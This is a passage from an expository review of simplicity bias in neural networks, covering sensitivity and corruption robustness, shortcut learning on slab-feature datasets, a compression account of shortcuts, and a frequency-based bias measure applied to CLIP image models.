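Low sensitivity could make networks more reliable on damaged images. CIFAR-10-C is a set of CIFAR-10 test images with 14 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and simulated weather. The two vision transformers were more accurate than ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on almost all of these corruptions, including several weather and digital ones, which have little in common with the Gaussian noise used to measure sensitivity.

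Vision transformers differ from convolutional networks in many ways, so Vasudeva and colleagues also lowered the sensitivity of ViT-small without changing its architecture. They did this in one version by adding noisy copies of the training images, and in another by using the penalty that had also led to flatter minima. Both methods improved accuracy on corrupted images, mostly for noise and blur. This is better evidence that sensitivity itself matters, although training on noisy images would be expected to help with noise in particular.

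In another experiment, a one-layer transformer learned addition modulo 113. It fitted its training data by about epoch 500 but did not generalize until epoch 9,800. Its sensitivity fell steadily from epoch 3,000, long before test accuracy improved, while the weight norm stayed flat. This is hard to reconcile with *Omnigrok*'s explanation that networks generalize late because their weights take a long time to shrink. Sensitivity briefly rose again after the network generalized.

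### When every architecture takes the shortcut

In 2020, before most of this work on architectures, Shah and colleagues asked which of several useful features a network relies on. They built datasets in which each feature alone predicts the label. The simplest feature is linear, with positive examples on one side of a threshold and negative ones on the other. In a "5-slab" or "7-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands. A feature's complexity is the smallest number of straight pieces a classifier needs to separate the classes with it. A typical dataset has one linear feature and 49 slab features.

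Shah and colleagues test whether a network relies on a feature by scrambling it. They replace its value in each test example with the value from another example chosen at random, so the values look normal but no longer carry information about the label. They then compute the AUC, which measures how well the network's scores separate positive from negative examples. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. If the AUC falls to 0.5 when they scramble the simplest feature, and stays at 1 when they scramble all the others together, the network relies on the simplest feature alone.

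Fully connected, convolutional and GRU networks all showed this pattern, with AUCs of 0.49 to 0.51 in the first test and 1.00 in the second. Four convolutional networks did the same on images that join an MNIST digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph. They ignored the photograph, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

A simplified dataset shows why this happens. Its linear feature equals the label, +1 or −1. Its slab feature is 0 for negative examples and randomly +1 or −1 for positive ones, so it is uncorrelated with the label. The first gradient steps therefore strengthen the weights on the linear feature and barely change those on the slab feature. Once the linear feature has reduced the loss to nearly zero, the gradients are small and learning slows. Shah and colleagues prove that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network ends up relying on the linear feature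 in this way.

#### Activation and initialization

Several checks gave the same result:

| What Shah and colleagues varied | Settings | AUC with the linear feature scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | ReLU, leaky ReLU, PReLU, tanh | 0.50 |
| Training method | SGD, Adam, RMSProp | 0.50 |
| Initial weight scale | 0.1 to 10 times two standard scales | 0.49 to 0.51 |

PReLU is a leaky ReLU whose negative slope changes during training, and RMSProp is an optimizer related to Adam. Dropout and an L2 penalty made no difference either.

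This does not necessarily contradict the evidence that activation and weight scale change the simplicity bias. Shah and colleagues varied the two separately, so their checks leave out tanh with large weights, the combination that weakened the bias in the experiments of Mingard and colleagues. They also leave out sine and Gaussian units. A linear feature that predicts every label removes almost all the pressure to learn anything else, so two networks with biases of quite different strength could both score 0.5 on this test.

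The comparison of architectures is similarly limited because Shah and colleagues applied a random rotation to the artificial data, which turns each input number into a mixture of all the features. Neighbouring inputs then have no special relation to each other, so convolution and recurrence have no structure to use. The digit images and photographs do have such structure, but the experiments on them include only convolutional networks.

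The starting weights mattered when they were not random. Shah and colleagues took a network that already relied on slab features, mixed its weights with random ones, and trained it on data that included the linear feature. The network switched completely to the linear feature if at least half of the mixture was random, but otherwise kept some of its reliance on the slabs. A complex starting function can therefore partly survive training in this setting, which supports Ramasinghe and colleagues against Teney and colleagues.

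#### Later findings on shortcuts

Later work, such as that of Teney and colleagues on learned activations, has shown that the activation function can affect which feature a network uses. Depth may matter too, as *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes later controlled experiments in which deeper networks were more prone to shortcuts. Those experiments also covered a feature's "availability", which is how likely a network is to use the feature for reasons other than how well it predicts the label.

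Marty and colleagues add the amount of data as a factor. They treat learning as compression, which minimizes the combined length of a rule and the corrections for the examples it gets wrong. A complex rule takes longer to describe, but the total length of the corrections it avoids grows with the number of examples. A learner should therefore start with simple shortcuts and move to complex features as the data increase. On a partly artificial benchmark, neural networks followed the same sequence of solutions as ideal compressors.

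This explains why networks ignore complex features when the simple one predicts every label, since no errors are left to correct. It does not explain another result from Shah and colleagues. They made the linear feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, so that no linear rule could exceed 95% accuracy, while each 7-slab feature still predicted every label. Fully connected networks still relied on the linear feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on new data, even after a search over learning rates and other settings.

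With 40,000 training examples, the linear rule predicts about 4,000 labels no better than chance, and correcting them takes about 4,000 bits. A 7-slab rule needs six thresholds instead of one, which adds only 100 bits at 20 bits per threshold. An ideal compressor would therefore switch to the slab rule. The networks had enough data to learn the slab features when the linear feature was absent, so the path that training took probably kept them from learning the slab rule. After learning the linear feature first, they could memorize most of the remaining examples instead of finding a better rule.

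### Image tasks that benefit from a stronger bias

In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) used larger networks to study which tasks a stronger simplicity bias helps. They used CLIP, an OpenAI model with one network for images and another for text, trained to match pictures with their captions. The image network in their versions was ResNet-50, ResNet-101 or the vision transformer ViT-B/16.

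Chang and colleagues argue that measures based on changes in the output confuse complexity with size. A steep straight line can change as much as a gentle wave. Their own measure therefore compares two kinds of change within the same network. They split images into low, middle and high frequencies, where low frequencies carry broad shapes and shading and high frequencies carry fine detail. They then take two images from different classes and gradually replace one frequency band of the first with that of the second. The strength of the bias is

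(output change per unit of low-frequency change) / (output change per unit of high-frequency change)

After further training on CIFAR-10, this ratio was 3.18 for ViT-B/16, 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101. The transformer is again the simplest by this measure, but the ratio differs more between the two convolutional networks (a factor of 2.8) than between ResNet-50 and the transformer (a factor of 2).

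Frequency here describes patterns in the image, whereas Fourier complexity describes how quickly the output varies as the input changes. For example, a network that adds up the pixels with alternating plus and minus signs responds strongly to fine detail, even though it is a linear function. Chang and colleagues argue that using fine detail in natural images usually requires a more complex function. That is plausible, but the ratio directly measures only which parts of an image the network responds to.

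To strengthen the bias of the ResNets, the researchers replaced ReLU with a smoother version. For the transformer they changed the multiplying factor in layer normalization, which can move the bias in either direction. The table shows which change gave the best score, with the score before and after:

| Task | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and two newer test sets | stronger bias, 90.7 to 92.1 | stronger bias, 91.8 to 92.7 | stronger bias, 93.7 to 94.0 |
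| Wildlife photographs (iWildCam) | stronger bias, 34.9 to 36.6 | stronger bias, 35.9 to 39.5 | weaker bias, 35.3 to 36.7 |
| Corrupted images (CIFAR-10-C) | stronger bias, 79.7 to 81.3 | stronger bias, 84.2 to 85.7 | no change, 91.4 |
| Adversarial attack (PGD) | no change, 41.2 | stronger bias, 33.9 to 35.5 | weaker bias, 21.7 to 32.5 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the wildlife photographs, which use F1 scores. An F1 score accounts for both missed and false identifications. PGD is an attack that uses the network's gradients to find tiny pixel changes that cause errors.

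The results differ most clearly between new photographs and attacks. The smoothest activation in the attack tests performed best with ResNet-50 on the CIFAR-10 test sets, but it reduced accuracy under PGD from 41.2% to 26.6%. Chang and colleagues suggest that resisting attacks requires more complex boundaries between classes. A smoother activation may also give the attacker more useful gradients, so part of the drop may reflect a stronger attack. Results were mixed for Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels without using gradients.

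The averages in the table combine familiar and unfamiliar camera locations, which makes the wildlife results look clearer than they are. For ResNet-50, the best setting raised the score at familiar locations from 42.5 to 46.2 but slightly lowered it at unfamiliar ones. For the transformer at unfamiliar locations, strengthening the bias and weakening it both raised the score from 24.7 to about 26.6, so differences of one or two points may be partly noise.

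Smoother activations also helped in some tests without further training. ResNet-50 improved from 70.4% to 73.5% on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-101 from 56.1% to 61.5% on medical images of tissue. But Chang and colleagues report the best setting for each dataset, and the original ReLU is one of the settings, so this comparison could not show a loss. The original ReLU was the best setting on several datasets.
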